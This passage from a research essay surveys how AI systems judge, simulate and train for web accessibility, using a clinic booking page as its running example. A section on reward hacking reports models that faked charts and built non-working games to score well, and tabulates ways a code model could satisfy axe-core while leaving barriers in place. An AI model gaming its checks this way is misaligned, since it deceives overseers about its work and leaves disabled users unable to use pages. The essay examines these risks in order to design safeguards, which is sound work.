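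The judges found 541 faults, or about 1.8 per interface. Vague button labels and vague links made up more than half. The paper's charts don't match the total given in its text. The counts for each type of fault add up to 1,086, and the averages for the three generators (0.3, 1.5 and 1.8 faults per interface) are too low to give an overall average of 1.8, so 541 is only a rough guide to how common these faults are.

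To see how much the judges missed, Calò and colleagues made 721 copies of the interfaces and planted one fault in each. They measured recall, the share of these faults that a judge found:

| Type of fault | Example | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Text alternative | A picture described as "image" | 95% |
| Link purpose | "Click here" | 88% |
| Button label | "Submit", with no context | 85% |
| ARIA label | A generic or inaccurate description | 85% |
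| Form label | "Field 1" | 85% |
| Heading | A heading unrelated to its section | 68% |

Gemini found 91.7% of the planted faults, Claude 83.7% and GPT-4o 79.9%. GPT-4o was the weakest on headings, where it found only 51% of the faults. A judge can recognise "Click here" as vague without reading anything else, but it has to read the whole section to recognise that a heading doesn't fit.

Recall doesn't count false alarms, and a judge that flagged every element would have a recall of 100%. To find out whether people would agree with the judges, four researchers with training in web accessibility reviewed 324 elements from nine of the interfaces. They often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.24. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

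κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each flag 30% of the elements. If they chose at random, they would agree on 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7²). A kappa of 0.24 means they agree on about 68%, which is not much better than chance.

Agreement between the experts and the models was also about 0.24. Calò and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges align with people about as well as people align with each other, which is true but a low standard. The experts disagreed most about borderline cases, such as whether "Submit" is clear enough on a page with only one form. A blind patient who has just filled in the clinic's booking form would probably know what "Submit" does. Calò and colleagues can't settle such questions because they didn't ask people who use assistive technology.

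A judge that reads code also can't assess anything missing from the code it is given. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) asked the model Kimi K2.5 to decide which of 662 pages had accessibility violations. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported violations that are correct), was 0.83 for faults of meaning but only 0.48 for faults of layout, which include poor contrast. The researchers had removed the style and script elements from each page's code to reduce noise, so the model often had no colour information for judging contrast.

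The model's overall F1 was about 0.65, similar to axe-core's. Half of the pages had violations and the other half were corrected versions, so a program that flagged every page would have scored 0.67. Some of the corrected pages may still have had faults, which would make the model's score too low. Even so, the result is poor evidence that a model can tell an accessible page from an inaccessible one.

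### Agents that use a screen reader

*ScreenAudit* gives GPT-4o a transcript closer to what a blind person hears. It moves TalkBack, the screen reader on Android phones, through an app screen and records the words TalkBack would speak for each element. GPT-4o then looks for faults in the transcript. In Amazon Music, for example, TalkBack read out one button as "res/drawable/ic_action_more.xml".

Six accessibility experts, one of them blind, identified 163 errors on 14 app screens. ScreenAudit found 69.2% of them with 72.3% precision. Google's Accessibility Scanner had almost the same precision but found only 31.3%. Telling GPT-4o to follow general advice about clear descriptions worked better than giving it a list of WCAG criteria.

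ScreenAudit can't judge a control that TalkBack never reaches. It missed a button for swapping the start and destination in a train app because the button never appeared in the transcript. The study also excluded one app that didn't work with a screen reader at all. The tool is therefore least informative about apps that are completely unusable for blind people.

*TaskAudit* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by comparing what a sighted person sees with what a screen-reader user can do. A model lists a task for each control in a screenshot. An agent that can't see the screen then attempts the tasks through a screen reader, and another model checks the record of those attempts for signs of a fault. On 54 app screens, TaskAudit found 48 of 78 faults that appear only during use, while existing checkers found between 4 and 20.

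The agent completed 96% of its tasks on screens without accessibility errors. Any simulated user needs a control like this, because if an agent often fails on accessible screens, its failure on the clinic's booking form is weak evidence that the form is inaccessible.

### How InterA11y decides that a page has failed

InterA11y, which did better than rule-based checkers on keyboard faults, uses a similar approach for websites. It evaluates ten success criteria, one at a time:

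1. Scripts collect evidence. They press Tab through the page and record where focus goes, activate controls, and submit forms with valid, invalid and missing information.
2. Simple rules and a language model pick out the elements that the criterion might apply to.
3. Fixed checks settle the clear cases. An image with no text alternative fails, for example, and a hidden element drops out.
4. For the rest, a model follows a rubric that states what evidence it needs and how to decide. It can request more evidence, such as a greyscale picture to see whether a chart depends on colour, or the words a simulated screen reader produces after an action.
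5. The model gives a verdict on each element.

Zhong and colleagues developed the system on their 682 small test cases and then tested it on the 197 elements from real pages. It found 79.0% of the faults, with a precision of 93.1%. The best earlier checker based on a language model found 44.4%. Recall was similar across four models, ranging from 76.6% to 84.1%.

Adding the rubrics to an earlier checker raised its recall on the test cases from 31.0% to 64.2%. Letting the model interact with the page then mainly reduced false alarms, from 26.7% of reports to 9.4%. Giving a model a browser wasn't enough by itself. Browser Use, a general-purpose agent, had the same rubrics but found only 36.0% of the faults on the real pages, and about a quarter of its reports were wrong.

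InterA11y is cheap enough to use often, at less than a cent per case with the cheapest model, though a case took 109 seconds on average. It found only about half of the faults in keyboard use and in feedback, such as error messages that a screen reader doesn't announce. Two accessibility experts and two of the researchers provided the labels. Nobody compared InterA11y's verdicts with disabled people's success on the same pages.

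### Rules about what should happen next

A11yLTLNav doesn't use a language model during testing. To build it, Ge and colleagues collected failures from 56 studies of people who are blind, have low vision or use only a keyboard. They turned the failures that a browser can observe into rules about sequences of events, written in linear temporal logic. One of the rules is

G(openModal(d) → X focusInside(d))

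G means "always" and X means "in the next state". Whenever a key press opens a dialog d, keyboard focus must be inside d immediately afterwards. Another rule covers closing the dialog:

G(escapeClosesModal(d, v) → X(focus = v))

If Escape closes d, focus must return to v, the control that opened it. To apply this rule, the program has to record which control the visitor used several key presses earlier, and a scan of the finished page can't do that.

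The program explores a site by pressing keys at random. It can press Tab anywhere, Enter and Space on controls, and arrow keys inside menus and calendars. After each press it records the focused element, the names and states of controls, and any message that assistive technology could announce. It reports a failure if the new state breaks a rule. When a visitor presses "Done" in the clinic's appointment dialog, the focused button disappears and focus falls back to the page. A rule against losing focus after a small change should catch this if the random key presses get that far.

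Ge and colleagues tested the program for 30 minutes on each of 31 websites, which a coding agent had generated as copies of real ones. The program reported 309 failures, and two of the researchers confirmed 274, for a precision of 88.7%. They didn't measure recall, but three runs together produced 424 confirmed failures, so the first run had missed at least a third of what the rules could detect.

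They also adapted TaskAudit's method to websites. The adapted agent had a precision of only 57.2% and took over nine hours per site. It made at least one mistaken action in 71% of its task attempts. Some of its false alarms occurred because it stopped too early. In one case, it reported that a ticket listing had no price, although the screen reader would have read out the price after a few more key presses. A person learning to use a screen reader might make the same mistake, but the agent reported its own mistake as a fault in the page.

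The random explorer has a different weakness. It has no task to complete, so it can detect a lost focus but not a booking form with questions in a confusing order. Its rules have the advantage of coming from disabled people's experiences rather than from the standard alone. But Ge and colleagues didn't check whether the 274 failures would stop anyone from completing a task.

### Agents and blind people on the same tasks

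*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) directly compares people with an agent on everyday computer use. Eight blind and low-vision people, eight sighted people and an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the same 60 tasks on a Windows computer. The sighted people completed 99% of the tasks and the blind and low-vision people about 85%. The agent completed 78.3% with a mouse and keyboard, but only 41.7% with the keyboard alone.

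| Type of task | Blind and low-vision people | Keyboard-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| System settings and files | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Web browsing | 92.7% | 50.0% |
| Document editing | 87.5% | 58.3% |
| Audio and video | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| Work across several programs | 65.6% | 16.7% |

The agent whose success rate came closest to that of the blind and low-vision people used a mouse and saw the whole screen, so a similar average is weak evidence that an agent behaves like them. The keyboard-only agent also saw the screen, and it could not use the speech from the screen reader running beside it. It often typed long commands where people moved step by step through folders and menus. It also often stopped without pressing "Save" or "Submit", while people checked that an action had worked before they continued.

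A third version of the agent saw a magnified part of the screen and completed 28.3% of the tasks. The blind and low-vision participants worked entirely from the keyboard, so their results are a poor standard for judging this version.

Newer agents would probably complete more of these tasks, but that wouldn't necessarily make them better stand-ins. All eight sighted participants recorded a selected area of the screen by dragging, while all eight blind and low-vision participants failed because the task required complex shortcuts they didn't know. An agent that knows every shortcut would succeed without revealing the barrier. The same could happen on the clinic's website if an agent reads the code, finds the `book()` function behind the clickable `div` and runs it directly.

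### Telling a model that it has low vision

A simpler kind of simulation needs only a prompt. A researcher writes "You have low vision" and asks the model what it can read. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) compared the results of this method on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with results from real people.

One test used the published results of 56 people with low vision. The prompt gave each person's diagnosis, contrast sensitivity and letter-chart acuity, and the model had to show the smallest print that person could read. Chen compared the models' answers with a rule that copies the letter-chart acuity. The rule was off by about one and a half lines on an eye chart. None of the models did better, and they mostly copied the same number. People with damage to the centre of the retina often need larger print for sentences than for single letters, but the models'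 answers didn't reflect this, even though the prompt included the diagnosis.

In another test, 14 models named objects in photographs. Describing blurred vision in the prompt had no effect on their accuracy. Blurring the photographs lowered it, and for seven models the loss was as large as for people. Results for colour blindness were similar. With a description alone, three leading models reproduced the expected confusion of colours in 13, 37 and 44 of 60 trials. When Chen changed the colours instead of describing the condition, the models reproduced it in between 54 and 59 trials.

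Changing the image therefore simulates low vision better than describing the impairment does. For most models, a filter built from each reader's measurements gave predictions that were about right on average, but its predictions for individuals were worse than those of the simple rule. It could help a laboratory compare two designs for a group, but it could not be used to determine whether a particular patient could read the clinic's opening hours.

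Giving a model example answers from a person may help it simulate that person a little better. Chen describes a study by Natalie and others of 40 people with low vision. When GPT-4o was given information about a person's vision, its agreement with that person was 0.59, no better than with a minimal prompt. Adding one of the person's own answers raised agreement to 0.70.

When Chen asked the models to estimate how a group of people would answer, rather than to answer as a member of that group, their estimates reproduced most of the effects of blur and optical illusions on human vision. A laboratory might therefore learn more by asking a model what share of screen-reader users would complete a booking than by asking it to answer as one of them. Chen's experiments didn't involve websites, so this remains untested.

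### The case against simulating disability

Many critics object even to accurate simulations. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues summarise the main objections: simulations reinforce stereotypes, trivialise disabled people's lives, misrepresent disability and exclude disabled people from design. Language models add to the concern about misrepresentation. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) examines how they can overcompensate for negative stereotypes with overly positive portrayals that are still subtly harmful. The clinic would learn little from a simulated patient who copes with every barrier.

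Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues accept these criticisms and recommend caution. They argue that simulation should support early design when disabled people can't take part, but should not replace them. *ScreenAudit* similarly argues that finding simple faults automatically leaves more time in user tests for complicated ones.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what a laboratory would do without the simulation. Nobody will hire disabled testers for each of the thousands of pages an agent writes in training, so a simulated user replaces no one there. In a final comparison of two agents, it could replace disabled testers the laboratory would otherwise have paid. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of the field, gives some reason to worry about this. It found that many evaluations used the researchers themselves, students or developers in place of end users, and that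 fewer involved disabled people.

### A test that a stand-in should pass

A useful stand-in should predict which tasks disabled people will fail on pages it has not seen before. None of the systems above has been shown to do this. InterA11y and A11yLTLNav predict what experts will call a fault, which is useful, but the number of faults on a page is a poor predictor of how many problems people have with it.

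Planted faults are an especially weak test of model judges. In Calò and colleagues' study, the model judges agreed closely with the record of planted faults, with a kappa between 0.69 and 0.94, but the experts' agreement with it averaged only 0.23. One possible reason, they suggest, is that planted faults form obvious patterns that models recognise easily. But artificial cases aren't always easier, since InterA11y's recall was about the same on its artificial test cases as on real pages.

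Testing a judge on planted faults also can't show whether it overlooks the faults the generator tends to introduce, because researchers choose the planted ones. A model that gives the clinic's booking button a mismatched label in an attempt to be helpful may approve that label when it acts as the judge. Using a different model as the judge may help, but models trained on the same web pages could still share this tendency.

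For a proper test, a researcher could ask screen-reader users to try 100 tasks on new pages and count a task as failed if fewer than half of them complete it. Suppose they fail 30. Two stand-ins also fail 30 each:

| | Stand-in A | Stand-in B |
|---|---|---|
| People and stand-in both fail | 9 | 24 |
| Only people fail | 21 | 6 |
| Only the stand-in fails | 21 | 6 |
| Both succeed | 49 | 64 |
| Agreement | 58% | 88% |
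| Kappa | 0 | 0.71 |

Both stand-ins predict the right overall failure rate, but A is no better than guessing at which pages fail. Its 21 missed failures are the most harmful errors, because those pages would seem ready to publish. Its 21 false alarms could lead an agent to change pages that already work.

The stand-in should also predict people's failures better than a simple count does, just as Chen's simulated readers had to beat the letter chart. If the number of critical violations axe-core finds or the number of steps in a task predicts failures equally well, the stand-in adds nothing for its extra expense. The comparison has to be separate for each group of users, since a stand-in that predicts blind people's failures may miss a mismatched label that blocks someone who uses speech input.

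Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues have released their recordings, so other researchers could start with those 60 tasks. But only 12 are web browsing tasks, and none uses a page written by a coding agent. A laboratory would need to run new tests with disabled people on pages its own agent wrote, and to repeat some of them when a new version of the agent starts making different mistakes.

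## Training a code model on checker scores

An accessibility checker can scan every page a model writes during training, which no group of testers could do, though it is a poor substitute for a disabled person. *A11YN* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used reports from the checker axe-core as the reward for training a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The rate of detected faults fell by 60%, and a model judge rated the pages' appearance as highly as before. A reward can therefore bring accessibility back into training, or at least the part that a program can detect. Nobody has tested whether disabled people find these pages easier to use.

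### One round of training

The method, called A11yn, uses 6,800 synthetic requests for web pages, covering everything from medical apps to card games. For each request, training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes six versions of the page.
2. A browser renders each version.
3. Axe-core scans it and rates the severity of each violation.
4. A formula turns the report into a reward.
5. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each page's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the page's advantage.
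6. An update makes the model more likely to write code like that of pages with a positive advantage, and less likely to write code like the rest. A small penalty discourages it from moving far from the original model.

The reward starts at 2.0 and falls with every violating element:

R = max(0, 2.0 − 0.1 × minor − 0.2 × moderate − 0.3 × serious − 0.4 × critical)

Suppose the model writes six versions of the clinic's booking page:

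| Version | Violating elements | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 serious, 1 moderate | 0.8 | 1.2 | +1.57 |
| B | 3 serious, 1 moderate | 1.1 | 0.9 | +0.89 |
| C | 2 critical, 2 serious | 1.4 | 0.6 | +0.22 |
| D | 3 serious, 1 critical, 2 moderate | 1.7 | 0.3 | −0.45 |
| E | 7 serious | 2.1 | 0 | −1.12 |
| F | 20 serious | 6.0 | 0 | −1.12 |

Version F has nearly three times as many faults as E, but both get zero, so training discourages them equally. If all six versions scored zero, the model would learn nothing from the group.

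This could happen often. In the evaluation, the average page from the original model had violations worth about 1.8 points, which is close to the limit. Claude Sonnet 4's pages averaged about 4.1 points. The websites that Huq and colleagues tested in 2026 had 80 violating elements on average, which would be worth at least 8 points. A laboratory would have to rescale this reward before using it to train a current agent on whole websites.

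### What improved

Yoon and colleagues tested the trained model on 300 requests that they based on real web pages. They compared it with larger models and with Feeda11y, a method that leaves the model unchanged and prompts it repeatedly to improve its page. The counts below are totals for all 300 pages:

| Model | Critical | Serious | Moderate | Inaccessibility rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 40 | 978 | 1,149 | 0.38 |
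| Original model with Feeda11y | 30 | 841 | 461 | 0.21 |
| Model trained with A11yn | 24 | 481 | 231 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 49 | 1,491 | 846 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 105 | 1,424 | 1,925 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 282 | 1,435 | 3,388 | 0.29 |

The inaccessibility rate adjusts for page size. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had more violations than the original 7B model but lower rates, apparently because they wrote much longer pages.

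Feeda11y achieved about three quarters of the improvement in the rate without training, though it used an extra 4,584 tokens per request. Training had a clearer advantage on serious violations, which it reduced by 51%, compared with 14% for Feeda11y.

About half of the reduction in violating elements came from a single rule, whose violations fell from 894 to 143. The rule requires all content to be inside landmarks, which are regions such as `<main>` and `<nav>` that screen-reader users can jump between. Landmarks are useful, but putting one `<main>` element around the clinic's content can clear dozens of these violations at once and still leave the form inside it unusable. Critical violations, the most likely to stop someone from completing a task, fell by only 40%. This is another reason not to judge a model by its total number of violations.

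Contrast violations fell from 702 to 418, while the average appearance score stayed at 3.6 out of 5. This is some evidence that pages can be attractive without faint text. However, GPT-4.1 gave the appearance scores, and a small decline might not show in an average rounded to one decimal place.

Yoon and colleagues did not report whether buttons and forms still worked. Their reward does not measure function, so training can neglect it without affecting the score, as it usually can with accessibility.

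### Smaller pages and a shared checker

Axe-core supplied both the reward and the final counts, so the counts don't show whether the model learned to write accessible pages or only to avoid triggering axe-core's rules.

The penalty also isn't scaled to the size of the page. Suppose the clinic's page has 40 elements, four of them with faint text, and earns 0.8. If the model removes half the elements, including two of the faint ones, the reward rises to 1.4, although the same share of elements is faint.

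Yoon and colleagues don't report how page sizes changed, but their other figures suggest that the number of elements fell by about 10%. Dividing the severity-weighted violation score by the inaccessibility rate gives about 14,200 elements before training (5,392 / 0.38) and 12,800 afterwards (1,918 / 0.15). This estimate uses rounded numbers and assumes that the rate is the weighted score per element. The printed score of 1,918 also doesn't match the violation counts beside it, which add up to 2,001 and would imply a decrease of only 6%.

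A slightly shorter page may have fewer unnecessary `div`s. It would be a problem if the model had left out form fields or instructions to avoid penalties, but the steady appearance score suggests that it didn't remove much visible content. Tsai and colleagues included a small bonus for richer code structure in their reward, and a similar term could discourage a model from shrinking its pages.

### Learning from corrected pages

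A model can also learn from examples of good repairs. For *WebAccessVL*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 1,500 synthetic web pages and had an annotator correct each one by hand. The annotator removed as many of the violations reported by IBM's checker as possible without changing the design, which took 7 to 10 minutes per page. Zheng and colleagues used 500 pages for training and 1,000 for testing.

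The model receives the faulty page's code, a screenshot and a report that gives the rule, message and location for each violation. It learns to produce the annotator's corrected version. When the trained model repairs a new page, the checker scans the result and returns any remaining violations for another attempt. Most pages stop improving after the second pass.

Zheng and colleagues also amplify the report's influence on each piece of code the model writes:

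ℓ = ℓ₀ + γ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₁ is the log-probability of the next piece of code when the model has the report, and ℓ₀ is its log-probability when the prompt asks for the page unchanged. If the report doubles the odds that the model chooses a darker grey for the clinic's text, setting γ = 2 quadruples them.

The best trained model reduced the average number of violations per page from 5.34 to 0.211, while GPT-5, prompted with instructions about the guidelines, left an average of 1.68. The trained model also preserved the design better. About 90% of its pages closely matched the appearance of the annotator's version, compared with 0.5% of GPT-5's.

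Learning from human corrections should make some shortcuts less likely. A11yn's reward increases with any change that removes a violation, even deleting the element, whereas the annotator showed the model how to fix the element instead. But the annotator used IBM's checker as a guide, and the same checker generated the reports and scored the results. The annotator had little reason to fix faults that this checker couldn't detect, so the model had little chance to learn to fix them.

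### A reward that its developers tested against outcomes

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) includes accessibility in a broader reward. It describes GenUI-Harness, a system that builds a temporary interface when a request leaves something open, such as which of several flights to book. A model judge rates the interface's quality, Q, from 0 to 1. The reward for a working interface is

r = 0.20 + 0.80 × Q × A

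where A is an accessibility factor between 0.5 and 1. It depends on the shares of labels or controls with three faults: labels that aren't plain text, labels longer than five words or 39 characters, and drop-down menus without a linked label. Failed attempts get lower scores that depend on how far they got, such as 0.02 for code in the wrong format and 0.10 for code that doesn't render.

This design avoids two of A11yn's problems. Deleting sound elements doesn't reduce the penalty, because the penalty depends on shares rather than counts, and failures of different kinds no longer look the same. But the accessibility factor is narrow and fairly weak. If every drop-down menu lacks a linked label and the other labels are fine, an interface with a quality of 0.8 still earns 0.76 instead of 0.84, even though a blind user might not know what any of the menus are for. The length limit could even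 discourage useful labels. "Book with Dr Osei on Monday", which worked for both screen-reader and speech-input users in an earlier example, exceeds it by one word.

The system's method for revising its reward is the more useful idea. The first version of the reward sometimes gave high scores to interfaces that looked plausible but had broken controls. To find such cases, a simulated user operates a sample of interfaces, another agent acts on the information submitted, and a program checks whether the database ends up as intended. Claude Opus 5 then compares these outcomes with the rewards, counting a reward of at least 0.5 as a prediction of success. It looks for patterns in the wrong predictions and proposes new rules. Before accepting a change, it recalculates the rewards for stored interfaces, so any difference in reward must come from the new rules.

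After two rounds of revision, a model with 4 billion parameters completed 58% of the test tasks in at least one of three attempts, more than any other system in the comparison. The revisions changed many parts of the reward at once, and the paper reports no separate measure of accessibility, so it doesn't show that the accessibility factor made the interfaces more accessible. The simulated user could also read the source code, so it may succeed where a person would get stuck.

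### Clearing the report without removing the barrier

If a change removes a penalty without helping anyone, training reinforces it just as it would a real improvement, so training can go wrong even if the model doesn't intend to cheat.

Models have already learned to exploit other rewards for generated pages. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models for making slides and interactive lessons. During training, one model began to imitate charts with styled text, which let it avoid the rules for real charts. The developers added a penalty for fake charts. Later they trained a model on a reward that relied on screenshots, and it learned to make games that looked convincing but didn't respond properly to players. Under the old judges, the score for games fell 9.7 points. When a program operated the games, the score fell about 36 points, to 18.8 out of 100. A model trained the same way, but with this test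 included in its reward, scored 57.6.

There is also evidence that fixing accessibility faults can create new ones. Oyelayo and colleagues found that a model's repairs reduced individual violations but sometimes added empty labels, or put `aria-hidden` on a dialog that contained working controls. *AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) combined a checker with language models and reduced a severity-based violation score by up to 84%. Yet in the paper's example of a corrected page, the body text is the same near-white as the background, so most of the text is invisible unless the page's separate stylesheet changes this.

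These models were following prompts to repair pages, so their mistakes don't show what a checker's reward would teach. *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score* doesn't show that either, because a person designed its tricks. None of the work on accessibility rewards described here reports a model that learned to game its checker, although A11yn's evaluation probably wouldn't have revealed it. The following cases are predictions from how axe-core works:

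| What the model could do on the clinic's page | Why axe-core reports no violation | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Label the phone field "Field 2" | The field has a name | Blind patients, who don't know what to type |
| Replace an unnamed icon button with a clickable `div` | The rule for button names doesn't apply to `div`s | Keyboard users, who can't reach it |
| Put faint text over a photograph | Axe-core lists the text for human review | People with low vision |
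| Hide an undescribed chart with `aria-hidden` | The rule for text alternatives skips hidden images | Blind patients, who don't learn that the chart exists |
| Leave out the appointment calendar | Missing elements have no violations | Everyone who needs to choose a date |

Axe-core catches one version of the hiding trick. One of its rules, described in Deque University's *ARIA hidden element must not be focusable or contain focusable elements*, reports hidden sections that contain controls a keyboard user can still reach. A hidden chart with no controls would not break that rule.

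Some of these shortcuts are more likely than others, because training can reinforce only what the model already does in some of its attempts. Models often write vague labels and clickable `div`s, so a checker's reward could easily make these more common. A model that almost never hides charts is unlikely to learn that shortcut from groups of six pages.

### Grading with a different checker

The easiest safeguard is to keep at least one checker out of training. A laboratory could use axe-core for the reward and then grade the model's pages with IBM's checker and QualWeb. If axe-core reported 60% fewer violations after training and IBM's checker only 20% fewer, the model would have learned patterns that satisfy axe-core's rules in particular. Yoon and colleagues could run this test on their existing pages.

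Adding a second checker doesn't help with faults that both miss, such as the "Field 2" label. Microsoft's *a11y llm eval report* adds hand-written tests for each of its 32 requests. For the clinic, such a test could check that keyboard focus returns to the right button when the appointment dialog closes. Without accessibility instructions, the eight models passed 12% of the time, and the best passed 25%. Writing separate tests for 6,800 training requests would take a lot of work, so this approach is more practical for a final evaluation than for the reward.

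### Judging what labels mean

A model judge could recognise that "Field 2" is a useless label, and Calò and colleagues suggest using their judges as a source of reward. A small specialised judge might need little enough compute to run on every page. Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on about 10,000 generated pages with planted violations of interface design principles. Its F1 score rose from 36% to 84%. The result is promising, but planted faults are a weak test of a judge, and a code model trained on the judge's scores would have thousands of opportunities to find faults the judge overlooks.

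The judge also has to be strict enough to tell attempts apart. In CogEvol, an early judge gave 91% of one model's pages the top mark for scientific correctness. Describing what each score means reduced that share to 3%, and the judge's overall ratings then agreed better with a human's.

A judge model can also look for tricks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers used a separate model to inspect every submission that passed its tests. If this judge found that the code had exploited the tests, the submission got no reward. For web pages, a similar judge could compare the code with the original request and look for missing features, hidden content and uninformative names. It would have to be accurate, because wrongly denying reward to good code would discourage the model from writing it.

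### Making the reward depend on a task

The strongest automatic safeguard is to test whether a visitor can do what the page is for. CogEvol gives a reward of zero to any page whose controls don't respond, however good it looks. A human rater gave 13 of 18 sampled pages of this kind at least some credit for their content and design. The developers kept the zero because partial credit would train the model to produce more pages that don't work.

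The same rule would suit accessibility. If an agent can book an appointment on the clinic's page with a mouse but not with a keyboard, the page should score zero even if everything else is perfect. This would correct a major weakness of checker scores, which barely change when a single fault blocks the task. But the agent has to be reliable, or pages will lose points in training for the agent's mistakes.

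*WebGrader* (2026) describes a way to check this before training begins. The method uses pairs of websites, one that works and one with a known fault, to improve an automatic grader until it distinguishes them more reliably. The grader's design is then frozen and used as the reward. For accessibility, one pair could be the clinic's page with a native button and the same page with a clickable `div`.

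Such tests may be affordable. A11yn's training run produced about 82,000 pages, six for each of its 6,800 requests on each of two passes. Running at once, 100 copies of InterA11y, the browser-based judge in the previous section, could check one case on every page in about a day, for less than about $820 at its lowest price. Testing a full booking would take longer than checking a single case, but a laboratory could save time by testing only some of the pages.

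### Checking the reward with people

Every automatic test misses something, so people should try some of the pages during training. CogEvol's developers tested pages by hand and found that 6 of 24 were unusable before they fixed the reward and 3 of 30 were unusable afterwards. This is weak evidence of improvement because the samples were small and the requests differed. The testers also noticed that some pages mixed two languages, a problem that the reward didn't account for and that continued after the fix.

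A laboratory could borrow GenUI-Harness's method of revising rewards and replace the simulated user with disabled people. Before training and at a few points during it, people who use screen readers, keyboards or speech input would try to complete tasks on a sample of new pages. If the reward keeps rising but they don't complete more tasks than before, the developers should stop training and examine the pages that earned high rewards but that people couldn't use, to find out why and what to change in the reward.

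This would also provide someone who notices which attribute the reward neglects, a role missing from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of regularly updating the proxy.

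## Collecting and weighing ratings from disabled people

Besides asking disabled people to check a reward occasionally, a laboratory could train a reward model on their comparisons of pages, as it already does with other people's. Each rating would cost much more, so it matters whether sighted people could give the same answers. Studies of image descriptions suggest that they partly can. But even when disabled people contribute ratings, the usual way of pooling them lets the majority outvote disabled people on whether they can use a page at all.

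### How well sighted people predict blind people's ratings

Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, asked 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people to rate 68 image descriptions, each as part of a Wikipedia article. The sighted people rated every description twice, before and after seeing the image. Kreiss and colleagues report that the two groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.5 for overall quality and above 0.6 for relevance. Seeing the image made little difference to either correlation.

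A correlation of 0.5 means that sighted people's ratings account for about a quarter of the variation in blind people's ratings. The true relationship is probably stronger, because only four blind people rated each description, which makes their average noisy. But the groups also differed systematically, in that blind people tended to prefer longer descriptions, while length had no clear effect on sighted people's overall ratings. Training a model on the sighted people's ratings would therefore not push it toward longer descriptions.

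The groups disagreed more sharply about charts. For *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) had 30 blind and 90 sighted people rank four kinds of chart description by usefulness. The first kind described the chart's axes and labels, the second its statistics, and the third its overall trends. The fourth gave explanations from outside the chart, such as the financial crisis behind a fall in share prices. Both groups valued descriptions of trends, but sighted people ranked outside explanations among the most useful and blind people ranked them among the least. In written comments, 63% of the blind readers opposed including the author's interpretations, compared with 4% of the sighted readers. The blind readers needed the text to replace the chart, while the sighted readers could see the chart and may have wanted the text to add to it.

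Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Sightation Counts*, tested whether sighted people's ratings can still train a model to serve blind people. They worked with diagrams from school science lessons. For each one, GPT-4o mini wrote a plain description and a "guided" one, for which it first received questions and answers about the diagram. Three groups rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Raters | Plain | Guided |
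|---|---|---|
| 30 sighted annotators | 3.98 | 3.96 |
| Sighted teachers at schools for the blind | 3.22 | 3.35 |
| Blind or low-vision teachers at those schools | 2.94 | 3.09 |

Kang and colleagues asked the three groups different questions, so sight may not fully explain why only the teachers' averages suggest a benefit. All three groups rated succinctness and diversity, and they agreed about which version was better on those two qualities. The sighted annotators rated the guided descriptions as less informative, while the blind teachers found them more useful as summaries.

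Kang and colleagues then trained two models on the sighted annotators' preferences and had blind teachers rate the output. Training improved the smaller model's descriptions by about half a standard deviation. For the larger model, the effect was −0.17 standard deviations with the plain prompt and 0.01 with the guided one. These figures are uncertain because only eight blind teachers took part, but they don't show that sighted feedback will help a model that is already fairly good.

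Automatic metrics don't avoid the problem. Kapur and Kreiss (2024), cited by Kang and colleagues, found that widely used metrics are biased against blind people's preferences. Kreiss and colleagues tested CLIPScore, a program that scores how well a text matches an image, and found that its scores didn't correlate significantly with either group's ratings.

Another approach is to let blind people set the criteria and sighted people apply them. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) did this for descriptions of street scenes. Six blind or low-vision people judged sample descriptions, partly by how afraid they would feel and whether they could act on the advice. They wanted a short overview first, then directions with distances in metres or steps. Because sighted people can't judge a blind person's fear, Kim and colleagues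 asked 25 sighted annotators questions they could answer from the photograph, such as whether the description mentioned the hazards and got the directions right.

This division of labour makes sense because each group can judge things the other can't. A blind person can't tell whether a description is true from the description alone. On the clinic's website, a sighted rater with written criteria could check that focus returns to the right button after the appointment dialog closes, but could not say how tiring it is to complete the whole booking with a screen reader.

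For web pages in general, sighted people are probably worse stand-ins than these correlations suggest. Both groups in Kreiss and colleagues' study read the same descriptions, so they had much the same information. But a sighted person using a mouse doesn't encounter the barriers on the clinic's page.

### Who supplies today's preference data

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, made an unusual effort to broaden the pool of raters. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons of chatbot responses by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity but not disability, so the number of disabled raters was left to chance.

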